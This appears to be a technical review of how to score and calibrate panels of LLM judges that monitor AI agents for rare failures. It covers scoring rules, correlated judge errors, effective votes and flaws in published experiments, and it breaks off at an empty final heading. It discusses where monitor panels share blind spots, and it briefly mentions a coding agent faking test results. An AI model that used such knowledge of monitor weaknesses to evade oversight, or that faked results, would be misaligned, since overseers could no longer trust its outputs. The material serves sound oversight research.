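If a judge gives an output probability p of being a failure, a proper scoring rule assigns a penalty of ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c)w(c) dc for a failure, and ∫ from 0 to p of c·w(c) dc for a sound output, where w(c) is the weight the rule places on the decision threshold c.

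*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the case w(c) = 2, where the integrals are (1 − p)² and p², which give the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals are −log p and −log(1 − p), which give log loss.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so only 10% of its weight falls on thresholds below 10%, where a company is likely to set an alarm for rare failures. It gives thresholds from 10% to 90% about eight times as much weight as those from 0.1% to 10%. Log loss gives these two ranges nearly equal weight, with slightly more on the lower one.

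This helps to resolve an old complaint. *The problem with the Brier score* considers two forecasts, 0% and 25%, for an event with a true probability of 10%. The Brier score gives 0% the better score, which the paper calls a mistake because 25% seems a reasonable attempt and 0% a complete failure. But the 0% forecast misleads users whose thresholds are below 10%, while the 25% forecast misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%, a wider range. If everyone who uses the forecast has a threshold of about 5%, the complaint is justified and the Brier score is the wrong measure for them.

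The 3% panel is a similar case. It flags all 10,000 outputs when the alarm is set at 1%, but only the same five as the 0.05% panel when the alarm is set at 10%. The difference that dominates both scores therefore doesn't matter to an engineer who uses the 10% threshold.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated the choice between sending an answer for human review and releasing it. In one simulation, two calibrated judges had independent evidence and half of the answers were faulty. At a threshold of 50%, the linear pool, the log-odds pool and the correct rule, which multiplies the judges' odds, all led to the same decisions, so a test of accuracy at that threshold would have found no difference between them. At 20%, both pools led to greater losses than necessary, with an avoidable loss of 0.182 in one comparison against a minimum of 0.165.

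### Choosing the weights

If a developer knows roughly where the alarm threshold will be, the simplest option is to score forecasts only over that range of thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They move every probability outside the range to its nearer end, calculate the Brier score, and subtract the score a perfect forecast would get under the same limits. With a range of 5% to 20%, probabilities of 0.05% and 3% both become 5%. The 0.05% panel and the 3% panel then tie, each with half the loss of the constant panel.

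The method was tested on predictions of breast cancer, for which experts recommend preventive treatment at thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had a much worse Brier score than the same kind of model without tuning (0.0415 against 0.0263), and a worse log loss. But within the recommended range, the tuned model had the lowest Brier loss of the four models, at 0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others.

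The weights can also be placed on only a few separate thresholds, as *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) explains. A company that sends outputs for review at a 1% predicted chance of failure and halts the agent at 10% could score its panel at those two thresholds alone.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the probability that an AI agent will succeed. It uses smooth weights over thresholds c, proportional to c^(α − 1)(1 − c)^(β − 1), and includes a version with α = 2 and β = 4. Low thresholds for success correspond to high thresholds for failure. Even if a developer applied the same weights directly to failure probabilities, only 8% of the weight would lie below 10%, less than under the Brier score. With α = 1 and β = 9, the share would be 61%.

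A score limited to a range is proper but not strictly proper, because errors outside the range don't affect it. The 3% panel is therefore not penalized for predicting 304 failures. A company that also uses the probabilities for a monthly count has to check the predicted count separately.

### Why not score only the failures?

After a serious incident, a company may try to find the judges that are good at catching failures by checking which ones gave the transcript a high score. This also rewards judges that give high scores to outputs with nothing wrong. On the 10 failures in the example, a panel that gives 90% to every output has a better Brier score (0.01) than the 0.05% panel (0.50).

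*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on the largest outcomes can favor a worse forecaster. In a simulation of a partly predictable quantity, it compares an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist had 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

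The same reversal appeared in their forecasts of US economic growth. A model whose parameters could change over time had a better log score than a simpler model over all quarters (0.833 against 1.044, where lower is better), but a worse score on the quarters with the lowest growth (2.016 against 1.626). The model with changing parameters was ahead again under a proper score that gave extra weight to low growth.

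Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If we multiply the penalty on failures by w, the best report for an output with a true failure probability of q is wq/(wq + 1 − q). In the extreme case, where we score only the failures, the best report is always 100%.

A milder version is to average the mean score on failures with the mean score on sound outputs, as *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* did as a check. With a base rate of 0.1%, this gives each failure 999 times the weight of each sound output, so a judge scores best by reporting 50% for an output whose true probability of failure is 0.1%. The distortion doesn't change the order of the outputs, so recalibration can undo it, but the raw probabilities would be useless for setting an alarm.

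A company can safely group outputs by the panel's score, for example by counting how many of those scored above 50% were failures, because exaggerating the scores would not improve a calibrated panel's results.

Threshold weights avoid the dilemma but can't make up for a lack of failures in the test data. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores weren't consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. When few or no observations fell in the region of interest, the forecaster that gave that region the least probability got the best weighted score. If 0.1% of outputs are failures, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A panel that always gives a 0% probability of failure would then get a perfect score under every proper rule discussed here.

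### Measuring detection directly

Recall alone has the same flaw as scoring only the failures, since a panel that flags every output will catch every failure. Comparing panels' recall at a fixed false alarm rate removes this flaw. If reviewers can handle 100 false alarms per 10,000 outputs, the relevant figure is recall at a false alarm rate of 1%. That figure doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right or how the panel would do at any other rate.

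The full area under the ROC curve, or AUC, covers every false alarm rate, including many that no company would accept. The 0.05% panel has an AUC of 0.75, because it ranks five of the 10 failures above every sound output and ties the other five with all the sound outputs. A panel that scatters the 10 failures at random through the top half of the ranking also has an AUC of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the 0.05% panel catches five failures, while the second panel catches 0.2 on average.

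The partial AUC counts only the part of the curve below a chosen false alarm rate, so it would separate these two panels. But it also ignores calibration, and it is harder to interpret as a loss. Flores and colleagues show that, for a calibrated model, it averages the loss from errors over thresholds that depend on the model's own scores rather than on how serious the user considers a miss.

A precision–recall curve shows what share of flagged outputs are failures at each level of recall. That is close to what a reviewer experiences, but precision depends heavily on the base rate of failures. A panel with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate has 90% precision on a test set where 10% of outputs are failures, but 7% precision in actual use if only 0.1% of outputs are failures. The curve also doesn't show whether the probabilities are right.

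The choice between these curves matters less when one panel is better throughout. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* explains that if one recalibrated forecast's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of its precision–recall curve, and it has at least as much resolution under every proper scoring rule. The measures can disagree only when the curves cross, as they do for the 0.05% panel and the scattering panel.

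Accuracy is the least useful measure here, since the constant panel is 99.9% accurate if it raises no alarms. Yet when Flores, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that the thresholds that maximize accuracy or F1, a combination of precision and recall, move towards 0 or 1 as events become rarer. The proposed replacement depends only on recall and the false alarm rate, so the base rate can't affect it. This assumes that a miss does more harm as failures become rarer, which may be true of banking crises. One faked test result probably does the same harm whether there are 10 others or 1,000, so using the measure for a coding agent would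 lead to too many false alarms.

Some evaluations of AI judges don't yet measure detection. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) scored 2,904 transcripts for severity from 1 to 10 and compared judges by rank correlation and mean absolute error. It names recall, precision and partial AUC as the standard for yes-or-no detection but leaves them for later work. Only 45 transcripts had the highest severity, so a panel that scored all 45 five points too low would add just 0.08 to its mean absolute error, which was 0.82 for the best panel of three.

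### What to report alongside calibration

The developer should report a panel's calibration together with its recall at a fixed false alarm rate, chosen to match how many alarms the reviewers can handle. Strictly increasing recalibration can't change this recall, so it reveals losses in detection even when calibration looks good. The developer should calculate it for the average, the maximum and each judge alone, using the same outputs. If one judge catches failures that the average misses at the same false alarm rate, averaging is hiding them. If the false alarm rate isn't settled, partial AUC is a reasonable substitute. A precision–recall curve is also useful if the test data have a realistic base rate.

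If the score triggers an alarm, the developer also needs a threshold-weighted score over the range where the alarm might be set, because recall at a fixed false alarm rate doesn't show whether an output scored at 10% has a 10% chance of being a failure. The calibration figure should cover the same range. As Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a model can support good decisions at one threshold even if it is miscalibrated everywhere else. For an alarm at 10%, the failure rate among outputs scored between 5% and 20% is more useful than an ECE over all 10,000 outputs, nearly all of which are sound and score close to zero.

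## How much independent information does a panel of AI judges hold?

A panel of nine AI judges can hold about as much information as two judges whose errors are unrelated, and a panel of 32 holds no more by the same measure. The judges tend to be wrong about the same items, even when they come from different companies. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary language tasks, so judges looking for rare failures may share more or fewer of their errors.

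### Effective votes

Averaging helps because the judges' errors partly cancel, and they cancel less when the judges are wrong about the same items. Let each judge's error be 1 on items it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. If every judge's error has variance σ² and the mean correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the variance of the average error of k judges is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the panel's number of effective votes,

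n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The panel has k effective votes when φ = 0 and one when φ = 1. The formula has the same form as the total weight in Lichtendahl and colleagues' model of shared evidence, so the number of effective votes has a similar ceiling, 1/φ.

In the earlier example, two judges that are each 80% accurate disagree half as often as independent judges would. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the pair has 1.33 effective votes. The right extremizing factor for that pair was 1.29, so the number of effective votes is a fair first guess at the factor to use when averaging calibrated judges.

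### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they picked the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

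| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

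At the MNLI correlation, no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6 effective votes. Five judges provide 1.96, and the other four add only 0.22.

Kohli predicted how independent judges would have voted by measuring how often each judge confused each label with each other label, then simulating votes at those rates. To allow for some items being harder for every judge, the simulation handled items with low, moderate and high human disagreement separately. This explained only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, but shared difficulty could account for more, because human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard.

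All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 29, which are among the 51, they all chose the same wrong label.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the MNLI panel's number of effective votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

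Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8, using a simulation that drew each person's label independently from the item's 100 labels. The simulated people share errors only because some items divide opinion, so even judges that never influenced each other would fall well short of ten effective votes on these items.

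### What 32 judges are worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three tasks to 32 mostly newer judges from ten companies, and had a somewhat different panel of 32 mark online comments as toxic or not. They found that a panel's effective size depends on what the panel is used for.

Effective votes measure only whether each judge chose the majority label. A second measure compares how the panel's votes divide with how people's labels divide. If people split 60/30/10 over three labels, a panel that splits the same way matches them perfectly, even though the first measure counts 40% of its votes as errors. The labels of m randomly chosen people differ from the full human distribution by an average squared error of J/m, where J depends on how divided people are. A panel with a squared error of E is therefore as accurate as J/E randomly chosen people.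 A third measure is the diversity of the judges' errors, meaning how many different directions their deviations from the human distribution take. Li and colleagues also convert this diversity into a number of people.

| Effective size of 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Match to the human distribution | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
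| Diversity of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The second row matters most to a developer who wants vote shares to work as probabilities. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar judges would raise the MNLI figure in that row only from 2.30 to 2.39.

Diversity can rise while the match to people gets worse. The diversity measure starts from k/(1 + (k − 1)q), which has the same form as the formula for effective votes, except that q is the mean of the squared correlations. Squaring shrinks moderate correlations, but they still add up when the judges' votes are averaged.

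Li and colleagues illustrate this with two panels of four judges, on items where people split evenly. Their numbers imply that the first panel consists of two pairs of identical judges, with no correlation between the pairs. In the second panel, any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The second panel is more diverse by this formula, at 2.29 against 2, because it contains no copies. But its squared error is 25% larger, since all four judges tend to deviate in the same direction.

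The diversity measure also rescales every judge's deviations to the same size, so a very inaccurate judge can raise a panel's diversity score. On AlphaNLI, the rankings of equal-sized panels by diversity and by squared error had a rank correlation of only 0.22 to 0.42. When Li and colleagues divided each panel's error by the average error of its members, the correlation rose to between 0.94 and 0.96.

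### Replacing redundant judges

The most accurate judges tend to be redundant. On each of the four tasks, Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven judges with the panel of the most accurate individual judges. In all eight cases, replacing one or two members of that panel improved both accuracy and diversity. The swaps they chose for diversity raised it by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These swaps also increased the panel's equivalent number of people, measured by its match to the human distribution, by 11% to 33%.

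The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can evidently add more than a strong one that repeats information the panel already has. But Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. Selection may be unnecessary for calibration, since *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that calibrated full panels beat selected ones.

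### Do different companies' models make different errors?

Using judges from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similarly small gaps among 15 models, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of tasks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test.

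A panel drawn from only one model family can hold much less independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of judges could provide only about 1.1 effective votes for Qwen3 and 1.5 for MiniMax.

Better models also seem to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues,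 2025) also found that better models made more similar errors, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A panel of models closely related to the monitored agent may therefore overlook the same problems as the agent.

Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper and faster type of grading model, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The human grades may be part of the cause, since they could follow conventions missing from the rubric.

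A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) checked product data with 21 judges, made by giving seven models three prompts each. Their mean correlation of 0.36 implies about 2.6 effective votes, yet the majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. Variety among models helped more than variety among prompts: three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

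### Failures that every judge misses

The mean correlation doesn't determine how often all the judges miss the same failure. Suppose three judges each miss half of all failures, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated, so the panel has three effective votes on failures. If the misses are fully independent, the whole panel misses 12.5% of failures. If either exactly two judges or none miss each failure, and the four possible patterns are equally common, the whole panel misses no failures. If either exactly one judge or all three miss each failure, and the four possible patterns are again equally common, the whole panel misses 25%. Each judge's recall and every pairwise correlation are the same in all three cases.

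Chen proved that this is a general problem for three or more models, and measured its size with 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The exact ratio of observed to predicted shared failures is uncertain because 17 is a small count, but the ratio grew steadily with the number of models.

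The format of the task also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model always picked the right answer from a list. When Chen removed the list and the models had to write their own answers, every model failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. Some of the correct choices from the list were presumably lucky guesses. Similarly, in a large panel of judges, one judge may flag a failure by chance without detecting the problem.

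If every judge passes a failed output, no rule that uses only their verdicts can distinguish it from a sound output that they all pass. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, and estimating their reliability from their agreement with one another. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. A third method, which weighted judges by their correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

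The judges' probabilities may still reveal such a failure. If all nine judges give it an 8% probability of being wrong, and give most correct outputs 1%, a threshold of 5% would catch it but a threshold of 50% would not. The scores can't be used to detect the failure only if the judges score it the same as correct outputs. In that case, the developer needs a judge with different information, such as the execution log.

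In other cases, some judges are right but are outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On roughly 14% of the questions, then, at least one model was right but the majority vote was wrong. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

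### How much confidence does agreement deserve?

Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The number of effective votes predicts the actual error rate fairly well. If we count the nine judges as 2.18 independent ones, each right 67.5% of the time and equally likely to choose either wrong label, they should be wrong on about 8% of the items on which they agree.

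A strong extremizing factor would make such a panel very overconfident. Suppose failures make up half of all items and nine calibrated judges each give an output an 80% chance of being a failure. A factor of 9, which would be right for independent judges, turns odds of 4 to 1 into 262,144 to 1, a probability of 99.9996%, while a factor of 2.18 gives 95%.

A panel used for monitoring more often agrees that nothing is wrong. Suppose 1% of outputs are failures and nine judges each catch 80% of failures and flag 20% of sound outputs. If the judges erred independently, one in 26 million of the outputs that none of them flagged would be a failure. If the nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes, about one in 2,000 would be. A company that assumed independence would expect almost no failures among a million unflagged outputs, when there might be about 500.

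Agreement among repeated samples from a single model can be even weaker evidence that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed GPT-4.1's answers to graduate-level science questions, with 50 answers per question. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable in Scarinci and colleagues' study. An expert checked 100 of them and overturned none, which suggests an error rate below about 3%. But these verdicts also matched the label the data generator had intended, so the panel's agreement wasn't the only evidence for them.

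Forecasts may overlap even more than verdicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for people. A correlation of 0.77 implies 1.2 effective votes for the three models. But it probably overstates how much evidence they shared, because forecasts of one event all miss in the same direction when the outcome is a surprise. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors even though neither has any evidence. A developer therefore shouldn't put this correlation directly into a formula for the extremizing factor.

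### Correlation on rare failures

When failures are rare, a correlation measured over all outputs depends almost entirely on false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are failures, and each of two judges misses half of the failures and flags 2% of the sound outputs. The table compares two such pairs, counting an output as flagged if either judge flags it. In the first pair, both judges miss the same five failures but raise false alarms independently. In the second, they raise the same false alarms but miss failures independently.

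| | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Failures caught out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Two judges, same misses | 0.02 | 1.95 | 5 | 396 |
| Two judges, same false alarms | 0.99 | 1.01 | 7.5 | 200 |

Measured by effective votes, the first pair looks almost ideal, but its second judge adds only false alarms. The second pair looks like a single judge, although it catches 50% more failures than one judge alone, with no more false alarms. To learn whether another judge would help, a developer has to measure the judges' correlation on failures separately.

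Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did this for false claims. If two judges miss shares p₁ and p₂ of failures and their misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each miss 20% of failures, both miss the same failure 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 9.8% of the time when the correlation is 0.36. Replacing one with a judge from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26, which lowers the joint misses to 8.2%. But if the new judge misses 25% of failures instead of 20%, the joint misses fall only to 9.5%.

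They found much the same when they used a probe to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations on five datasets. The mean correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims in different-family pairs, only slightly less than the 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate judge can therefore matter more than choosing one from another company.

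Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without labels. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower bound on shared errors.

Tests with planted defects are closer to monitoring. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being more capable rather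 than from using two different models. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compared five models on code review, reports that none of them found anything in 19 of 150 samples.

All these tests used failures that were common by design, so none measured how often judges miss the same failures when those failures make up only 0.1% of an agent's outputs. Judges might miss more of the same rare failures if those failures are unlike anything in the models' training data, or fewer if the judges have different tools and instructions. A developer can collect known failures and count how many every judge misses, but a small collection leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even if at least one judge flags each of 30 known failures, the whole panel could still be missing nearly 10% of failures of that kind.

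## What have experiments shown about the calibration of LLM judge panels?

Few experiments have measured the calibration of LLM judge panels. In the largest one, a recalibrated full panel beat a panel of only the most accurate judges, but the labels probably have a flaw that makes the recalibrated results uninformative. In a smaller study with balanced labels, a plain average of seven judges clearly beat the best single judge on one benchmark and was almost useless on another. Most other studies measured accuracy or agreement with people, neither of which shows whether a panel's probabilities are right.

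### The first juries

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) helped popularize panels of LLM judges with *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) decided by majority vote whether answers to questions were correct. They compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice for a single judge.

Verga and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare these verdicts with those of human graders. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance.

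| Agreement with people (kappa) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it was only slightly better than its best member on two of them and slightly worse on the third. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

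The panel also ranked chatbots well, using the average of the judges' scores instead of a vote. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's. The panel cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

None of these results measure calibration. Kappa depends only on the final verdicts, so a panel that assigns each verdict a 51% probability gets the same kappa as one that assigns the same verdicts 99%. Verga and colleagues didn't report how often a two-to-one vote was right, which a developer would need to know to turn the votes into probabilities.

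### All the judges or only the best ones?

Li asked whether a developer with labelled data should keep every judge or only the most accurate ones. The experiments used four benchmarks of paired responses: JudgeBench (350 pairs, 38 judges), RewardBench (2,985 pairs, 104 judges), RewardBench 2 (1,865 pairs, 174 judges) and LLMBar (419 pairs, 53 judges). The panel estimated the probability that one response was better than the other, so Y = 1 doesn't mean a failure here. Li fitted the method on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

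The method first weights the judges. A judge that was right on c of n labelled pairs gets a weight of

log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)).

A judge that was right on 140 of 175 pairs gets a weight of 1.37. One that was right on only 60 gets −0.64, so its votes count in reverse. The panel's log-odds are the sum of the weighted votes, which is the right rule if the judges' errors are independent.

The second step is beta calibration, which replaces the panel's probability p with one whose log-odds are

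a log p + b log(1 − p) + c,

where this c is a constant that can raise or lower every probability. Li fitted a, b and c on labelled pairs, with a small penalty for moving away from the values that leave p unchanged.

The table gives the log loss before and after beta calibration. The first row uses the plain share of votes instead of weighted votes.

| | JudgeBench, before | After | RewardBench, before | After | RewardBench 2, before | After |
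|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges, vote share | 0.568 | 0.023 | 0.348 | 0.020 | 0.629 | 0.021 |
| All judges, weighted | 1.218 | 0.016 | 0.411 | 0.006 | 1.454 | 0.006 |
| Best five, weighted | 0.583 | 0.019 | 0.214 | 0.007 | 0.679 | 0.013 |
| Best three, weighted | 0.497 | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.520 | 0.014 |

Before calibration, dropping the weaker judges more than halved the log loss of the weighted panels on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. After calibration, the full panel had the lowest loss. On LLMBar, its loss was also 0.012 to 0.014 lower than that of the best five judges, although the best ten did about as well as all 53. Li concluded that developers shouldn't discard judges just because they are inaccurate.

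### Why another judge can't hurt in theory

Li supports this advice with a proposition about an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probability of Y = 1 for every pattern of votes. Adding judges to a panel never worsens this predictor's expected Brier score or log loss.

For the Brier score, the ideal predictor's loss is the variance in Y that remains after it has seen the votes. The law of total variance gives

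E[Var(Y|S)] = E[Var(Y|T)] + E[Var(E[Y|T] | S)].

The last term measures how much the extra votes change the prediction, and it can't be negative. For log loss, the improvement equals the information about Y that the extra votes add to the first votes. Li states the result for judges with independent errors, but neither argument needs that assumption.

Suppose half of all outputs are failures, one judge is right 80% of the time, and a second, with independent errors, is right 60% of the time. The first judge alone has a log loss of 0.500. If both judges flag an output, the true chance of failure is 86%, and if only the first does, it is 73%. Using these probabilities lowers the log loss to 0.487. Accuracy stays at 80% because the second judge's verdict never changes which outcome is more likely.

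The proposition doesn't apply to a simple count of votes. The count is the same whether only the better judge or only the weaker judge flagged an output, so both cases get 50%. Even with perfect recalibration, the count's log loss is 0.535, which is worse than using the better judge alone.

### Are the recalibrated results real?

Li's recalibrated results are implausibly good. On JudgeBench, the majority of judges chose the right response on 70% of pairs. Recalibrating the judges' vote share, a single number for each pair, raised the accuracy to 100% and lowered the log loss to 0.023.

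The majority is wrong on about 104 of the 350 pairs. If each label records whether the first or second response is better, and the better response is equally likely to be in either position, we should expect roughly half of these errors in each direction. Moving the cut-off away from 50% corrects errors in one direction but creates new ones in the other, so no increasing curve could bring the accuracy close to 100%.

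The results do make sense if nearly all the labels are the same. If the data record a vote as 1 whenever the judge is right, the correct answer is 1 for every pair. The constant in beta calibration can then push every probability towards 100%, however the judges voted. Li writes that a verdict counted as correct when it matched the side with the better response, which could have produced this coding. The paper otherwise defines the label only as a ground-truth value of 0 or 1, and links to no code that would show which coding was used.

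Two other results support this. Li also tried isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, and its log loss was 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest possible when probabilities can't go above 99.9%. Li attributes this to memorization of the calibration data, but a method that had memorized one half of the pairs should make mistakes on the other half. A single mistake at 99.9% confidence would add 0.04 to the average loss on 175 test pairs. The rank correlation between the raw and recalibrated scores was also undefined, which happens when every recalibrated score is the same. A constant prediction can have a loss of 0.001 only if essentially all the labels agree.

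In Li's calibration plots, the panel's probabilities covered the whole range from 0 to 1 before beta calibration, but were all above 0.8 afterwards. With balanced labels, about half of an accurate panel's probabilities should be close to 0.

Li checked the method on random labels and found a log loss of 0.70 to 0.75, about the same as guessing. But random labels contain both classes, so this check couldn't reveal that the original labels contained only one class. A better test would be to swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs, reversing the votes and the label together.

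If the labels are all the same, always answering 99.9% without consulting any judge would have a log loss of 0.001 and beat every panel in the table. The small differences between the recalibrated panels would mostly reflect how close to 100% the penalized curve could move each panel's probabilities. Li's main comparison therefore deserves very little weight until someone repeats it with balanced labels. The same goes for the claim that about 30 labels are enough. With 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling had identical losses on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the code switched methods for small samples.

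### What survives

The results before beta calibration are probably sound, because they don't depend on how Li coded the labels. Reversing every vote on a pair along with its label changes the weighted panel's probability from p to 1 − p but leaves its loss the same.

Experiments have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. On JudgeBench, the weighted full panel was at least 90% confident on 87% of pairs but right on only 78% of those. We should expect this overconfidence from a rule that treats 38 judges as independent when they share many errors. On RewardBench, the plain vote share was underconfident. The majority was right on 90% of pairs, but at least nine in ten judges agreed on only 6% of pairs.

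Temperature scaling is also unaffected by the coding, because it treats both responses alike. It is the only form of recalibration in the paper that clearly can't exploit one-sided labels. It lowered the weighted full panel's log loss to 0.545 on JudgeBench and 0.229 on RewardBench, but the panel of the best three judges had lower losses, 0.497 and 0.200, without any recalibration.

### A test with balanced labels

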